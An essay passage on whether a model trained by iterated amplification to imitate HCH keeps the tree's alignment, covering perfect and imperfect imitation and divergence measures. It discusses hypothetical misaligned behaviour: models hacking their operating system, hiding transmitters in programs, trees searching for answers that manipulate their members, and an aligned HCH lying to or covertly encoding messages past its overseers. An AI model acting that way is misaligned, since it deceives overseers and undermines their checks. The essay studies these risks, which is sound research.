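# Whether a model trained to imitate idealised human deliberation keeps its alignment

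## The deliberation tree and how a model is trained to imitate it

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised process in which a human answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without limit. It comes from *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who first posted the text in January 2016. Nobody can run HCH, but one proposal for building safe AI is to train a model to imitate it in stages. The hope is that if the model answers as a huge group of careful humans would, it will also be as safe as that group. The worry is that a model can copy the group's answers without taking on the intentions behind them.

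Christiano defines HCH using a question-answering machine that belongs to a man named Hugh. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. The Hugh in that definition therefore has a machine too, which gives him access to another Hugh, and so on. HCH is the limiting case of a deliberation tree, which is any finite process that splits a question into subquestions, answers them separately and recombines the answers. A node is one human, or one model call, answering one question in the tree.

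*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Hugh, at the top of the tree, gives three copies of himself one subquestion each: which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The copy working on usefulness finds his question still too big, so he splits it among three more copies, who work out whose needs each design serves, how many passengers it will carry, and how often it will break down. The copy working on cost does the same with construction, maintenance and disruption. Any copy whose question is small enough answers it directly. The answers then go back up the tree, and Hugh might learn that the better design also costs more. He has to make a value judgement about whether the difference is worth the money. The tree has no standard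 for a good answer beyond how the humans combine the answers they receive.

The recursion has to stop somewhere. If Hugh passes his question on unchanged, every copy does the same and nobody works on it. Vaniver, a commenter under Christiano's text, suggested the natural rule that Hugh should answer the question if he can and otherwise split it into simpler ones. Without a rule like this, the definition doesn't pick out a single process, because if Hugh only repeats what the machine tells him, any answer from the machine fits the definition. Another commenter, cousin_it, raised the more troubling case of an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions when the questions are not well-founded, and that ruling out a bad one would take work.

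HCH is used as a stand-in for a person's considered judgment because people's snap answers are a poor guide to what they would conclude after long thought with good help, and nobody can wait for the long thought. It replaces one person thinking for a very long time with very many copies thinking briefly. Christiano called it the best way he had to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", while granting that it had plenty of problems. Estimates of its power are guesses. Asked about a tree ten levels deep, in which each human works for one day and can put ten questions to the level below, he thought it might be roughly capable of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could pass around pointers to one another's work. He added that most people were less optimistic, and cousin_it replied that one day is too short even to get fluent in calculus. A tree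 of that size has about 1.1 billion nodes, so one answer would take about three million years of human work.

A more practical motive for using a tree of humans is that it would give the model something better to imitate than a single human. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a summary of Christiano's scheme, describes a trade-off between imitation and learning from rewards. A model that imitates a human expert stays within the range of known human behaviour, which limits the danger, but it can do only roughly what the expert can. A model that learns from rewards for good outcomes can go well beyond the expert, but somebody has to write down the reward. In practice they write down a proxy, and even an almost-right proxy can have a disastrous optimum.

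### The training loop

Since nobody can run the tree, the scheme builds an imitation of it from the bottom up. It starts with a model M(0) that answers at random. Hugh is given questions and can consult copies of M(0), but they are no use to him, so he answers what he can alone. A new model, M(1), is then trained to give the answers he gave, so it can handle the simple questions that Hugh manages unaided. In the next round, Hugh gets harder questions and can consult copies of M(1). He splits each question into pieces simple enough for M(1) and combines the answers. M(2) is trained on the results, and the process repeats.

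Amplification is the step that makes a stronger but slower system by letting a human consult many copies of the current model. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for a human answering a question with access to a model M. Distillation trains a fast model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of a slower or larger system, the teacher. One amplification followed by one distillation makes a round:

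M(n+1) = Distil(Amp(M(n)))

The human is the same in every round. Only the helpers improve.

Suppose that distillation is perfect and that Hugh asks two subquestions per question. M(1) then stands for one Hugh. M(2) stands for a Hugh with two helpers, each equivalent to one Hugh, which makes three. M(3) stands for seven, and M(n) for 2ⁿ − 1, as a reader of Cotra's post worked out. With ten subquestions instead of two, ten rounds cover the tree of 1.1 billion nodes. Each round still uses no more than one human and a handful of model calls per question. The scheme would be impractical without this saving, which depends on each distillation being good enough to build on.

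Under the same assumption, a question whose tree ends after five levels gets its final answer in round five, and later rounds don't change it. Once every question has its final answer, the model has reached a fixed point, M = Amp(M), where it answers every question exactly as a human consulting it would. This is again Christiano's definition of HCH. Hubinger therefore describes HCH as the limit of imitative amplification, which trains a model to give the answer that a human consulting that model would give. He notes in a footnote that the limit requires a perfect predictor on all possible inputs, and so infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

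In practice the rounds overlap. Christiano and colleagues ran four processes in parallel. The first samples a question, has the human ask a fixed number of subquestions, gets the current model's answer to each, and stores the transcript along with the human's final answer. Because human time is scarce, the second trains a separate model to predict which subquestion the human would ask next and what the human would conclude. The third combines this predicted human with copies of the main model to produce many question-and-answer pairs, and the fourth trains the main model on those pairs. In their tests, a hand-coded algorithm took the human's place. The training questions have to include the kinds of subquestion that come up along the way, or the copies of the model will answer those subquestions badly.

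The main model is trained only on the question-answer pairs, not on the subquestions behind each answer. The decomposition is, in the paper's words, "discarded as an artifact of training", and the model may reach the same answers in a different way. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a strength, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than solving it as a whole. It is also a reason for caution, because part of the case for trusting a tree of humans is that a human chose each step, and this isn't true of the model's steps.

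Researchers are still considering the scheme. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists it under its usual name, iterated amplification, as a candidate method for supervising models that surpass their human supervisors. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) says it builds alignment into strong systems directly, but that human task decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks.

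### Forecasting the tree, or running a tree of predictors

A predictor could stand in for HCH in two ways. It could read the two transit designs and forecast which one HCH would choose, so that a single forecast replaces the entire tree. Or it could make a much smaller forecast of what one human would say after consulting some helpers, where each helper is the predictor making the same kind of small forecast. Christiano calls this second arrangement HCHᴾ, with P for the predictor, and says it is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH. HCHᴾ keeps the tree but replaces Hugh at every node with a forecast of what he would say.

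Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general and to be easier to implement. It should be easier to implement because a laboratory can collect examples of a human answering with helpers, whereas nobody has any answers from HCH to train a forecaster on or to score it against. Its predictions should be worse because a bad forecast low in the tree becomes an input to the forecasts above it. In a comment under the same text, Rafael Harth described building HCHᴾ level by level, starting with a learned prediction of the unaided human and using another training process for each further level, so that the full object would take infinitely many.

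The target of the training loop is HCHᴾ. This is always what a human would say after consulting the current model, and the loop never has access to what HCH would say. After training, the model can answer in one pass with no visible tree, which looks just like a direct forecast from the outside. Although the model's training targets come from a tree of predictors, the model itself need not work like one. Arguments about the safety of the tree's structure apply to how those targets were produced, and extending them to the finished model requires a further argument.

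Christiano's text also describes a version in which the learner gives whatever answer a human consulting it would rate most highly. Training a model this way is called approval-based amplification. He guessed that this version could probably match the full ability of the underlying learner, and that HCHᴾ probably could not. However, it replaces imitation with a search for answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of things they should not.

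### Trying to win and playing well

"Aligned" has a narrow meaning in this debate. Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano now calls this intent alignment (AXRP podcast, 2021). If an assistant buys you apples because it thinks you like them, but you actually prefer oranges, it has made a mistake and is still aligned. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. This kind of failure is benign because the system does badly only when it lacks the ability or information to do well. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended.

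An honest error can become something close to an opposing goal if a system guesses a person's preferences slightly wrong and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies the guess. Christiano calls his definition of alignment "extremely imprecise", in part because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. He thinks it is a mistake to say that a system tries to do whatever its training rewarded, since evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness and humans do not generally set out to maximise it.

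The difference between alignment and capability is clearer in the game of Go. A program whose moves make most sense as attempts to win, but which loses to any moderately skilled opponent, is aligned with the goal of winning but not very capable. Suppose a second program rates board positions more or less arbitrarily and has a powerful search for ways to reach the ones it rates highly. It will be very good at steering the game, but toward positions that have little to do with winning. Judged only by their victories, both programs are bad players, but more search power would make only the first better at winning.

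DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is also a working example of the loop. It has a neural network that suggests moves. As Cotra explains, a slow search uses the network to find better moves than it would suggest by itself (amplification), and training then teaches the network to predict the result of the search (distillation). Each distillation is only an approximation, so it loses a little skill and a little alignment with the goal, but the program improves because the search regains more than the training loses. Iterated amplification could in principle survive imperfect distillation in the same way, if the human in each round corrects the previous model's mistakes. But every game of Go ends with a winner, which exposes mistaken ratings, while answers to a question about transit policy can be checked only by the human's judgment.

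A trained model's alignment can fail at two points. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger distinguished the loss function, the score that training pushes a model to improve, from the objective the model actually comes to follow. Outer alignment concerns whether the loss matches what people want. Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) calls a loss outer aligned at optimum if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and unlimited data, is intent-aligned. For imitative amplification the optimum is HCH, so outer alignment at optimum depends on whether HCH is itself aligned. Inner misalignment is the other failure, in which a trained model pursues a goal other than the one its training loss expresses. A student could match the tree's answers throughout training while following a goal that happens to recommend the same answers on those questions. According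 to Hubinger, outer and inner alignment together yield intent alignment, but this does not guarantee good results, because a well-meaning system can be incompetent in situations unlike its training.

Cotra states that the loop stays safe only if amplifying an aligned model gives an aligned system and distilling an aligned system gives an aligned model. If both always held, alignment would carry over from each round to the next indefinitely. The question of whether the final model keeps the tree's alignment then divides into four. The first is which properties of HCH a perfect imitator would have, and which depend on how the humans work rather than on what they answer. The second is how much harm the errors in real imitation do, and whether a model that is nearly right on average can still be badly wrong where it matters. The third is whether anything corrects these errors, which otherwise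 add up across the nodes of one tree and from each round of training to the next. The fourth is what happens in experiments. Nobody has run HCH, so experimenters use groups of humans or other models as the teacher, and their results apply to HCH only as far as the teacher resembles it.

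## What a perfect imitation would inherit

The main argument that imitating HCH is safe concerns a model that imitates it perfectly. Hubinger made the argument in 2020, knowing that nobody will ever train such a model. He starts with the perfect case because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise hard for it. Among current models, those with a lower loss may also behave better, but stronger models push the loss down into a range that nobody has examined, where this link may break. If only aligned models can reach the lowest possible loss, the link at least holds at that minimum. Hubinger grants that a model can still go wrong before reaching it.

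### The argument and the definition

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The best possible imitator of a human who consults the model is HCH.
2. HCH contains only humans, and the people running the scheme can choose and instruct them.
3. A group of well-chosen, well-instructed humans is trying to do what we want.
4. Therefore every model with the best possible imitation loss is trying to do what we want.

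The conclusion says that the imitation loss is outer aligned at optimum. To define this formally, Hubinger takes the set of all functions from inputs to outputs and treats each function as a possible model M. A loss L gives each model a number, and lower is better. Write ℓ* for the lowest number that any model gets. Then:

L is outer aligned at optimum if every M with L(M) = ℓ* is trying to do what we want.

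An objective fails this test if even one model that minimises its loss is bad, but the word "trying" allows for honest mistakes, which Hubinger expects even HCH to make.

Hubinger reasons that if the limit of training contains only humans, and the designers control what those humans do, then the designers should be able to ensure that all the optimisation comes from the humans. Optimisation here means any search for outputs that bring about a particular result. He does not think he can say the same of approval-based amplification, where models optimising for approval sit between the humans in the tree. He acknowledges that much depends on which humans they are and what policy they follow. He suggests, for example, instructing them not to run arbitrary Turing machines, meaning that they should not carry out by hand the steps of a program whose purpose they don't know.

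### Whether HCH is the only optimum

HCH may not be the only solution of M = Amp(M). Besides the brainwashing answer, cousin_it gave a subtler example in the comments on Christiano's text. The machine might be convinced that God exists and that the proof cannot be communicated. Every Hugh who asks hears this from a machine he trusts and repeats it, so the only support for the belief is the machine's own answers. A model with this conviction gives exactly the answers that a human consulting it would give, so its imitation loss is zero.

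Richard Kennaway, another commenter there, proposed a stricter form of Vaniver's rule, with the questions ordered by size so that no chain of ever-smaller questions is infinite. Suppose each question comes with a budget, each subquestion must have a lower budget, a Hugh with a budget of zero has to answer alone, and Hugh always responds in the same way to the same input. The Hughs at zero hear nothing from the machine, so their answers are the same in every solution. The Hughs at one hear only those answers, so theirs are the same too, and so on up the tree. There is therefore exactly one solution for each budget. The brainwashing answer can't sustain itself, because somebody at the bottom would have to write it without having read it. However, the tree is now finite, and what it can do depends on the budget.

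The definition also covers every model with the lowest loss, including some that nobody would want. A reader of Hubinger's argument suggested modifying an optimal model so that it first hacks the operating system it runs on, or simulates minds that suffer, and then answers as before. The modified model has the same loss because its answers are the same, but it is plainly not trying to do what we want. Since any optimal model can be modified this way, no loss that depends only on answers can be outer aligned at optimum.

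Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which information enters or leaves the model as part of its input and output. A model that tampers with the operating system would then have a different output from HCH, and so a higher loss. This rules out the hacking in theory, but a real training run compares only the answers, not whatever else the computer was doing. His definition also doesn't rule out the suffering minds, which might never affect anything outside the model. To exclude those, the loss would have to depend on how the model works inside.

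Perfect imitation does better against unwanted extras hidden in the answers themselves. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI asked to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves cubes, but the test would miss it if the program also manipulated the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Training an AI to pass the test therefore does nothing to keep such extras out. An exact imitation of a human would hide a transmitter in its program only if the human would. Yudkowsky doubts that Christiano's scheme as a whole can work, but says this advantage of imitation is why he continues to be excited about Christiano's thinking. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but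 he did not think it was plausible and planned instead to have a smarter system look for the extras.

A commenter on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* pointed out that a model can always get a perfect loss on a finite set of questions by memorising the answers, and a memorised list doesn't seem to be trying to do anything. Hubinger's argument avoids this problem by assuming unlimited data. A list of HCH's answers to every possible question would behave exactly like HCH, and any good intentions in it would be those of the humans who produced the answers. Hubinger leaves the problem of finite data to inner alignment.

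Theorists also disagree about what counts as "optimal" prediction. Some imagine an ideal predictor that considers every possible explanation of its data and gives more weight to the simpler ones. They argue that it would take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation whose operators choose its data to influence its predictions. Its forecast of Hugh's answer could then be whatever those operators want. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* objects that this is a bad definition of optimal prediction, because almost nothing would be outer aligned under it. The essay proposes that an optimal predictor should know whether it is in a simulation. If it isn't, its best prediction of Hugh's answer is what Hugh will actually say. A real predictor could still get this wrong, and the essay would class that as an inner alignment problem.

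With these repairs, it is reasonable to accept that a perfect imitator would match HCH. But each repair makes the ideal training run more demanding, and so less like any real one.

### Workers who cannot see the whole

The premise that a group of well-instructed humans is trying to do what we want is harder to defend. Yudkowsky objects that alignment doesn't automatically pass from the parts of a system to the whole. He compares the tree to the Chinese room, philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling pieces of paper, and the room gives fluent answers in Chinese. Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese, because nothing in it does. Yudkowsky thinks a whole can understand things that its parts don't, but then the person inside has no influence over what the room says. If the room orders dinner in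 Chinese, the person can't make it order a dish he likes. In Yudkowsky's view, an agent's good intentions apply only to what the agent understands.

Yudkowsky had asked Christiano what a large tree would look like before a model was trained to replace it. Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, none of them aware of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and reports that Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

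His test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. The method uses second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the loss changes as the network's parameters change, but avoids writing out the full table of them, called the Hessian. For a network with a million parameters, that table would have a trillion entries. The question is whether any number of workers could invent this method if each starts the day knowing only arithmetic, is clever enough to understand algebra by the evening, and is then gone.

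Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation as his example because it has no simple metaphor. Acceleration gives people a feel for second derivatives, but he can think of nothing similar that would let somebody without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design, let alone invent it. He suspects that the workers could succeed only by operating a program that does the thinking for them, with no more insight than a dog trained to do the same job. Letting them depart from the program's rules for reasons of conscience wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the method was serving a good purpose or a bad one.

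Christiano replied that his case had never depended on aligned parts making an aligned whole. He said that misalignment is "the result of specific optimization pressures in the system". He wants to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any harmful optimisation, and then repeat the process. He accepted that aligned agents can together carry out an unaligned optimisation, in which case the scheme has achieved nothing.

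Yudkowsky described one way this could happen. A big enough tree might in effect run an evolutionary search for whatever answers its members approve of most. If the search was much smarter than the members, he expected it to find answers that manipulate them. Christiano agreed with this too, but they disagreed about whether the tree could become very capable without such a search. Christiano called this a disagreement about the "decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to settle it with experiments on simpler tasks, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning at the time.

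Part of the objection depends on how short the workers' lives are. Rafael Harth noted under Christiano's text that HCH is a family of processes, one for each choice of human and thinking time. Yudkowsky believes that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos "could do nice things", although it could still go wrong as a civilisation. The one-day limit comes from the training method. Each training example requires a human to do the work of one node, and nobody could collect enough examples if each took a month. A tree whose nodes had years to think would be easier to trust, but there would be almost no data for training a model to imitate it.

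### Optimisation that nobody chose

A tree could also contain optimisation that no member started. In a large enough group, some ideas spread because people tend to repeat them, whether or not they are true. This is memetic selection, and it can build up complicated patterns of thought that nobody designed, much as natural selection builds organisms. Hubinger wrote that all the optimisation in HCH should come from the humans, and he gave memetic selection as his example of what to keep out. It could arise even if every human in the tree had good intentions. One reader remarked that human society is also just a lot of humans, yet it often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do.

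Christiano's *Universality and consequentialism within HCH* (2019) asks what to do if HCH itself contains malicious optimisation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, says in his summary for the Alignment Newsletter (2020) that selection among the ideas of 10¹⁰⁰ humans should be much stronger than the selection that produced the human species.

As a remedy, Christiano proposes having the tree check its own work, using two procedures that call each other, Filtered-HCH and Filter. Filtered-HCH answers questions as HCH does, by consulting further copies of itself, but it passes the record of its work to Filter before returning an answer. Filter uses Filtered-HCH to find the best argument that something is wrong with the record, then checks whether that argument is good enough to reject it. It does this three times and takes the majority result. If the record fails, Filtered-HCH returns a blank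 symbol instead of an answer. The checkers treat the record as untrusted input, although the original computation relied on it as its own work.

Shah sketches why this might help. He supposes that a computation of a given size turns malicious with probability ε, regardless of the question and of what happened before. A check takes k times as much computation, so it fails with a probability of roughly kε. A malicious result gets through only if at least two of the three checks fail, which has a probability of around k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is ten, the risk falls from one in a million to around one in ten billion. This assumes that the failures are independent. A question that reliably turns the computation malicious could make all three checks fail at once, and Shah says that he particularly did not understand how the proposal handles this case. He also wanted a concrete example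 of how malicious optimisation could arise among humans who see only inputs that are safe for them.

The filter has a further requirement. A malicious pattern in the tree in some sense "knows" how it is going to cause harm, and the checkers have to know this as well. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to define the property they need, which he calls ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system has it if, for any computation simpler than itself, we would trust the system's beliefs over any beliefs that we could reasonably ascribe to that computation. To make "trust" precise, let 𝔼 stand for our own expectations, 𝔼¹ for the system's and 𝔼² for those of the other computation. The system's beliefs dominate if, for every quantity X and every simple fact Φ about what the two of them believe,

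𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ].

Under this definition, our best guess at X is what we expect the system to say, whatever we learn about the two sets of beliefs. If the system puts the chance of a bridge failing at 30 per cent and the other computation puts it at 70, we go with 30. The definition concerns which we would trust, and we could be mistaken. Christiano thinks this is good enough, because we would then not expect a plan to trick the system to succeed.

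Universality could be the narrower assumption that Yudkowsky said was missing, one that is actually true and could support the alignment of the whole system. No single worker would have to understand Hessian-free optimisation, as long as the tree could explain the purpose of any given part of its work in a way its members could judge. Christiano says that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is universal, and nobody has shown that it is.

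He also says that HCH would not have it if the humans read any input they were given, because complicated enough inputs are likely to make people behave badly. He would limit each human to a set of inputs small enough for them to behave reasonably on all of it. Although he is the main proponent of HCH, he warns that even then a team might behave badly in odd situations when each member was sheltered from odd inputs.

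### Aligned at what level of ability

HCH is easy to make safe if the humans in it can be restricted. One critic of Hubinger's argument suggested telling them to answer only simple arithmetic questions. A tree like that would do no harm, but it would be useless for anything people want from advanced AI. The critic concluded that calling HCH aligned is meaningless without saying how capable it is supposed to be.

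Hubinger had been treating alignment and competitiveness, meaning whether the system would be as useful as less careful alternatives, as separate issues. When someone complained that the people in a tree might be unable to do complex work without running programs they didn't understand, he had replied that this was a point about competitiveness. He said there were many valid reasons to think that HCH is not competitive, and that he was sceptical only of the reasons for thinking it unaligned.

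In response to the arithmetic example, he conceded that the critic had a good point. He restated his claim as being that an HCH built from actual humans who are given careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He preferred to talk about HCH for a specific human, because nobody knows what strange things a tree might have to do to reach a specific level of ability.

This position is sensible but weaker than the original argument, which concluded that the loss was outer aligned at optimum. The revised claim is only that one kind of failure is more likely than another. It leaves open Yudkowsky's fear that the instructions that keep a tree safe are the same ones that stop it from inventing Hessian-free optimisation. Christiano had described this tension in his original text, where he wrote that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect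 the human's interests. He did not know whether a prudent human could get both the capability and the alignment.

Hubinger mentions sudden insight as one possible limit on ability. If hard problems need flashes of intuition and a tree of humans can't reproduce them, a perfect imitation won't have them either. Another researcher in the discussion with Hubinger thought imitation was probably the safer method wherever humans could solve a problem by splitting it up, without searching for whatever wins approval. But he worried that many problems can't be solved this way, including the problem of finding better ways to split up problems than humans already use. People would then fall back on the search, which would bring back its dangers.

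Christiano and Hubinger also differ on how much the humans should read. Christiano limits what each human sees to protect against harmful inputs. Hubinger doubts that a tree of humans limited to very small messages could do very much, and he defends a version of HCH in which they read more. *Towards formalizing universality* acknowledges part of this limitation. People have some knowledge that they can use only when they read at length, so a tree of humans with restricted inputs could not know everything that we know, and by our own standards it would fail to be universal. Christiano thinks this is probably all right, but he calls the issue "definitely subtle".

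### Faults that come with the human

Suppose a model perfectly imitates a capable and well-behaved HCH. Yudkowsky agrees that an exact imitation of a person is exactly as aligned as that person. He would be willing to give Christiano "the keys to the universe", expecting to get them back. But a perfect imitation also has the person's faults, in a situation the person has never been in.

In HCH, Hugh has enormous resources, and people don't always act the same way when their circumstances change that much. Someone who would never do something today might do it if they had a trillion dollars. Hugh's values may carry over to HCH, but his plans depend on what he can do, and HCH can do far more. So Hugh's honesty in ordinary life doesn't guarantee that HCH would always be honest.

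HCH can fail to answer a question because it is aligned. In a contrived case, somebody asks for the capital of France, and HCH knows after deliberating that the answer "42" will save the world and any other answer will doom it. A good person in that position would say "42", so HCH does too. The same problem arises in more ordinary cases. The users might ask a question whose answer would do a little good, when the answer to another question would do a thousand times as much. Or HCH might foresee a disaster and conclude that there is too little time to persuade people honestly. If Hugh would lie in that situation, HCH will lie too.

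Defenders of the scheme can answer that they need only a meek research assistant that works on whatever question it gets, even a foolish one, and helps people build something better later. Such an assistant would be good to have, but perfect imitation doesn't provide it. The model was trusted because it does what the human would do. If it stays meek where the human would not, it is no longer imitating the human, and its good behaviour in those cases needs another explanation.

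A strict format, such as one that accepts only the name of a city, limits what Hugh can say but doesn't change his motives. If he thinks the world depends on getting "42" across, he will look for a way to encode it in city names, and a perfect imitation will do the same.

The choice of human offers more room for improvement. In practice "Hugh" would probably be a team of researchers with agreed rules and good tools, and a team may be less prone than one person to odd ideas or rash decisions. The team would still have its own values, which will differ in places from everyone else's. *Towards formalizing universality* describes the same limit on trust. If Google engineers use the test to evaluate their AI, Christiano writes, they can conclude at most that they themselves believe it serves users reasonably well. A user with different beliefs might disagree. "What we want" in Hubinger's definition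 has to mean what some particular people want, and a perfect imitation inherits the wants of the people it copies.

A model that inherits Hugh's judgment is also harder to check. An overseer who catches a model lying would normally take the lie as a sign of misalignment. But a perfect imitation of HCH might lie because a well-meaning Hugh would have done so for the overseer's own good, and the overseer can't tell from the lie alone whether the model is misaligned.

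## How close an imperfect imitation must be

Any model trained to imitate HCH will differ from it somewhere. In the exchange that MIRI published, Yudkowsky wrote that it wasn't obvious to him how fast an imitation loses the alignment of the person it copies as it becomes less exact. He also thinks exact imitation is hard. It is harder to build a Go program whose play a scholar can't tell from that of the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than to build one that beats him. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator, yet can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concludes that a model able to imitate humans exactly would have to be a superintelligence, which is what the scheme is supposed to make safe. A weaker model would be less dangerous to train, but it could only approximate the humans, and the argument for its safety would depend on what "approximate" means.

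### Measures of closeness

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. A tree of humans can be described in the same way, since Hugh might answer differently on different days. Comparing a student with its teacher therefore means comparing two lists of probabilities.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the deliberation it imitates give to any set of answers. It is 0 when their probabilities are identical and 1 when no answer can come from both. If an answer is equally likely to come from either source, the best possible judge who sees it guesses the source correctly with probability ½ + ½ × (total variation distance).

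KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is an average of logarithms:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

KL(P‖Q) is the average, over answers drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under P than under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The order of P and Q matters. KL(teacher‖student), usually called forward KL, is large when the student rarely gives answers that the teacher often gives, and infinite if the teacher gives any answer that the student never gives. KL(student‖teacher), or reverse KL, is large when the student often gives answers that the teacher hardly ever gives, and infinite if the student gives any answer that the teacher never gives.

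In the earlier Rubik's Cube example, suppose the tree never hides a transmitter in the program, while the student hides one in one program in a thousand and otherwise copies the tree exactly. The total variation is 0.001 and the forward KL is about 0.001 nats, so the student looks excellent by both measures, but the reverse KL is infinite.

Reverse KL is clearly the most useful of the three measures for ruling out harm. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an AI that maximises a flawed reward while a constraint keeps it close to a trusted policy, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. If the reverse KL is finite, anything that is impossible under the trusted policy stays impossible under the AI's. A limit on total variation is much less useful for ruling out harm. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest reward can become more likely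 than they were under the trusted policy, and those are the actions the designers fear. A limit of 0.001 lets the AI take such an action one time in a thousand, even if it would never happen under the trusted policy.

Even reverse KL protects much less when the teacher's probability is tiny instead of zero. Suppose the tree hides a transmitter in one program in a billion, and the student hides one in one program in a thousand. The student does so a million times as often, but its reverse KL is only about 0.013 nats.

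Ordinary training also minimises the wrong direction of KL. It draws an answer from the teacher and scores the student by the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to that answer. This score is called log loss, and its average equals the forward KL plus a constant that the student can't affect. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) shows that behaviour cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning, minimises forward KL, while other well-known methods minimise other measures, including total variation. The choice of forward KL is partly forced by the data available. As *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) explains, demonstrations are samples of what the expert did, so a learner can use them to estimate KL(expert‖learner). Estimating the reverse KL requires the expert's own probabilities, including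 for things the expert never demonstrated.

A laboratory could try to get around this by training a predictor of the human and then keeping the student close to the predictor in reverse KL. This doesn't work in general, because the student can be close to the predictor, and the predictor close to the human, while the student is far from the human. Cohen and colleagues give a small example in which a human never takes a certain action, but the predictor gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The forward KL from human to predictor is only about 0.001 nats, so the predictor has trained well. A student that matches the predictor exactly has zero reverse KL from the predictor but infinite reverse KL from the human.

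### Stacking blocks

Christiano was more worried about a student that can't copy its teacher than about the kind discussed so far, which could but falls slightly short. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, he imagines a human training a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over in a way that looks nearly the same as the human's failures.

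We can treat quick success, slow success and failure as the three possible outcomes. The human never succeeds slowly and the robot never succeeds quickly, so failure is the only outcome they share.

| What the robot does | Total variation | KL(robot‖human) | KL(human‖robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0.95 | 3.0 nats | infinite |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise succeeds slowly | 0.95 | infinite | infinite |
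| Always succeeds slowly | 1 | infinite | infinite |

Total variation ranks the robot that always fails as closer to the human than the robot that always succeeds. A robot that fails as often as the human and otherwise succeeds slowly is only as close as the one that always fails, because total variation gives no credit for its slow successes. Reverse KL breaks this tie in favour of the robot that always fails. So does the probability that the robot and the human do the same thing on a given trial, which is 5 per cent for the robot that always fails and 0.25 per cent for the mixed one.

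Christiano says that constant failure minimises the KL divergence, but this is true only of KL(robot‖human). Log-loss training minimises KL(human‖robot), which is infinite for every robot because none of them ever does what the human does 95 per cent of the time, so it can't rank them. A neural network rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, so the divergence would usually be finite, but constant failure would still minimise it. If every robot had a one-in-a-million chance of a quick success, KL(human‖robot) would be about 12.9 nats for the robot that otherwise always fails and 13.1 for the one that mixes failures with slow successes. The mixed robot scores worse because it gives probability to slow successes, which the human never has.

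The human wants a slow, successful stack but never produces one. Christiano concludes that there is no guarantee that an imitator that can't match its target "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that people wouldn't even want that guarantee.

An obvious fix is to use a measure that counts some differences as smaller than others. The Wasserstein distance does this. It takes a chosen distance between each pair of outcomes and calculates the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one list of probabilities into the other. If a quick success and a slow one are 0.1 apart, and any success and a failure are 1 apart, the mixed robot scores 0.095, the one that always succeeds slowly 0.145, and the one that always fails 0.95. These scores are much more sensible, although the best (lowest) one still goes to a robot that copies the human's failures. But somebody has to choose the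 distances between outcomes, which is easy for blocks and hard for written answers to a question about transit policy, where changing one word can change the meaning of the whole answer.

jessicat, in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, a short text from March 2016, suggests something similar for human-imitators in general: score them mostly on the aspects of behaviour that people care about. If the human's answer is a number, for instance, the score could depend partly on whether the model's numbers have the right average. The text doesn't claim that this is safe. Where the AI isn't doing a task as a human would, *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* warns, it might be acting dangerously. Every aspect left out of the score is one that the imitation argument no longer covers.

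### Errors that nobody chose

Yudkowsky asked in what way the imitation would be inexact, and considered how each possibility would affect the guarantee that a program has nothing harmful hidden in it.

If the imitation is close in Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two outputs written as lists of numbers, he expects the guarantee to disappear "pretty damn fast against smart adversarial perturbations". A clever enough adversary can add a transmitter to a program by changing very little of it, so the harmful version can be very close to the harmless one.

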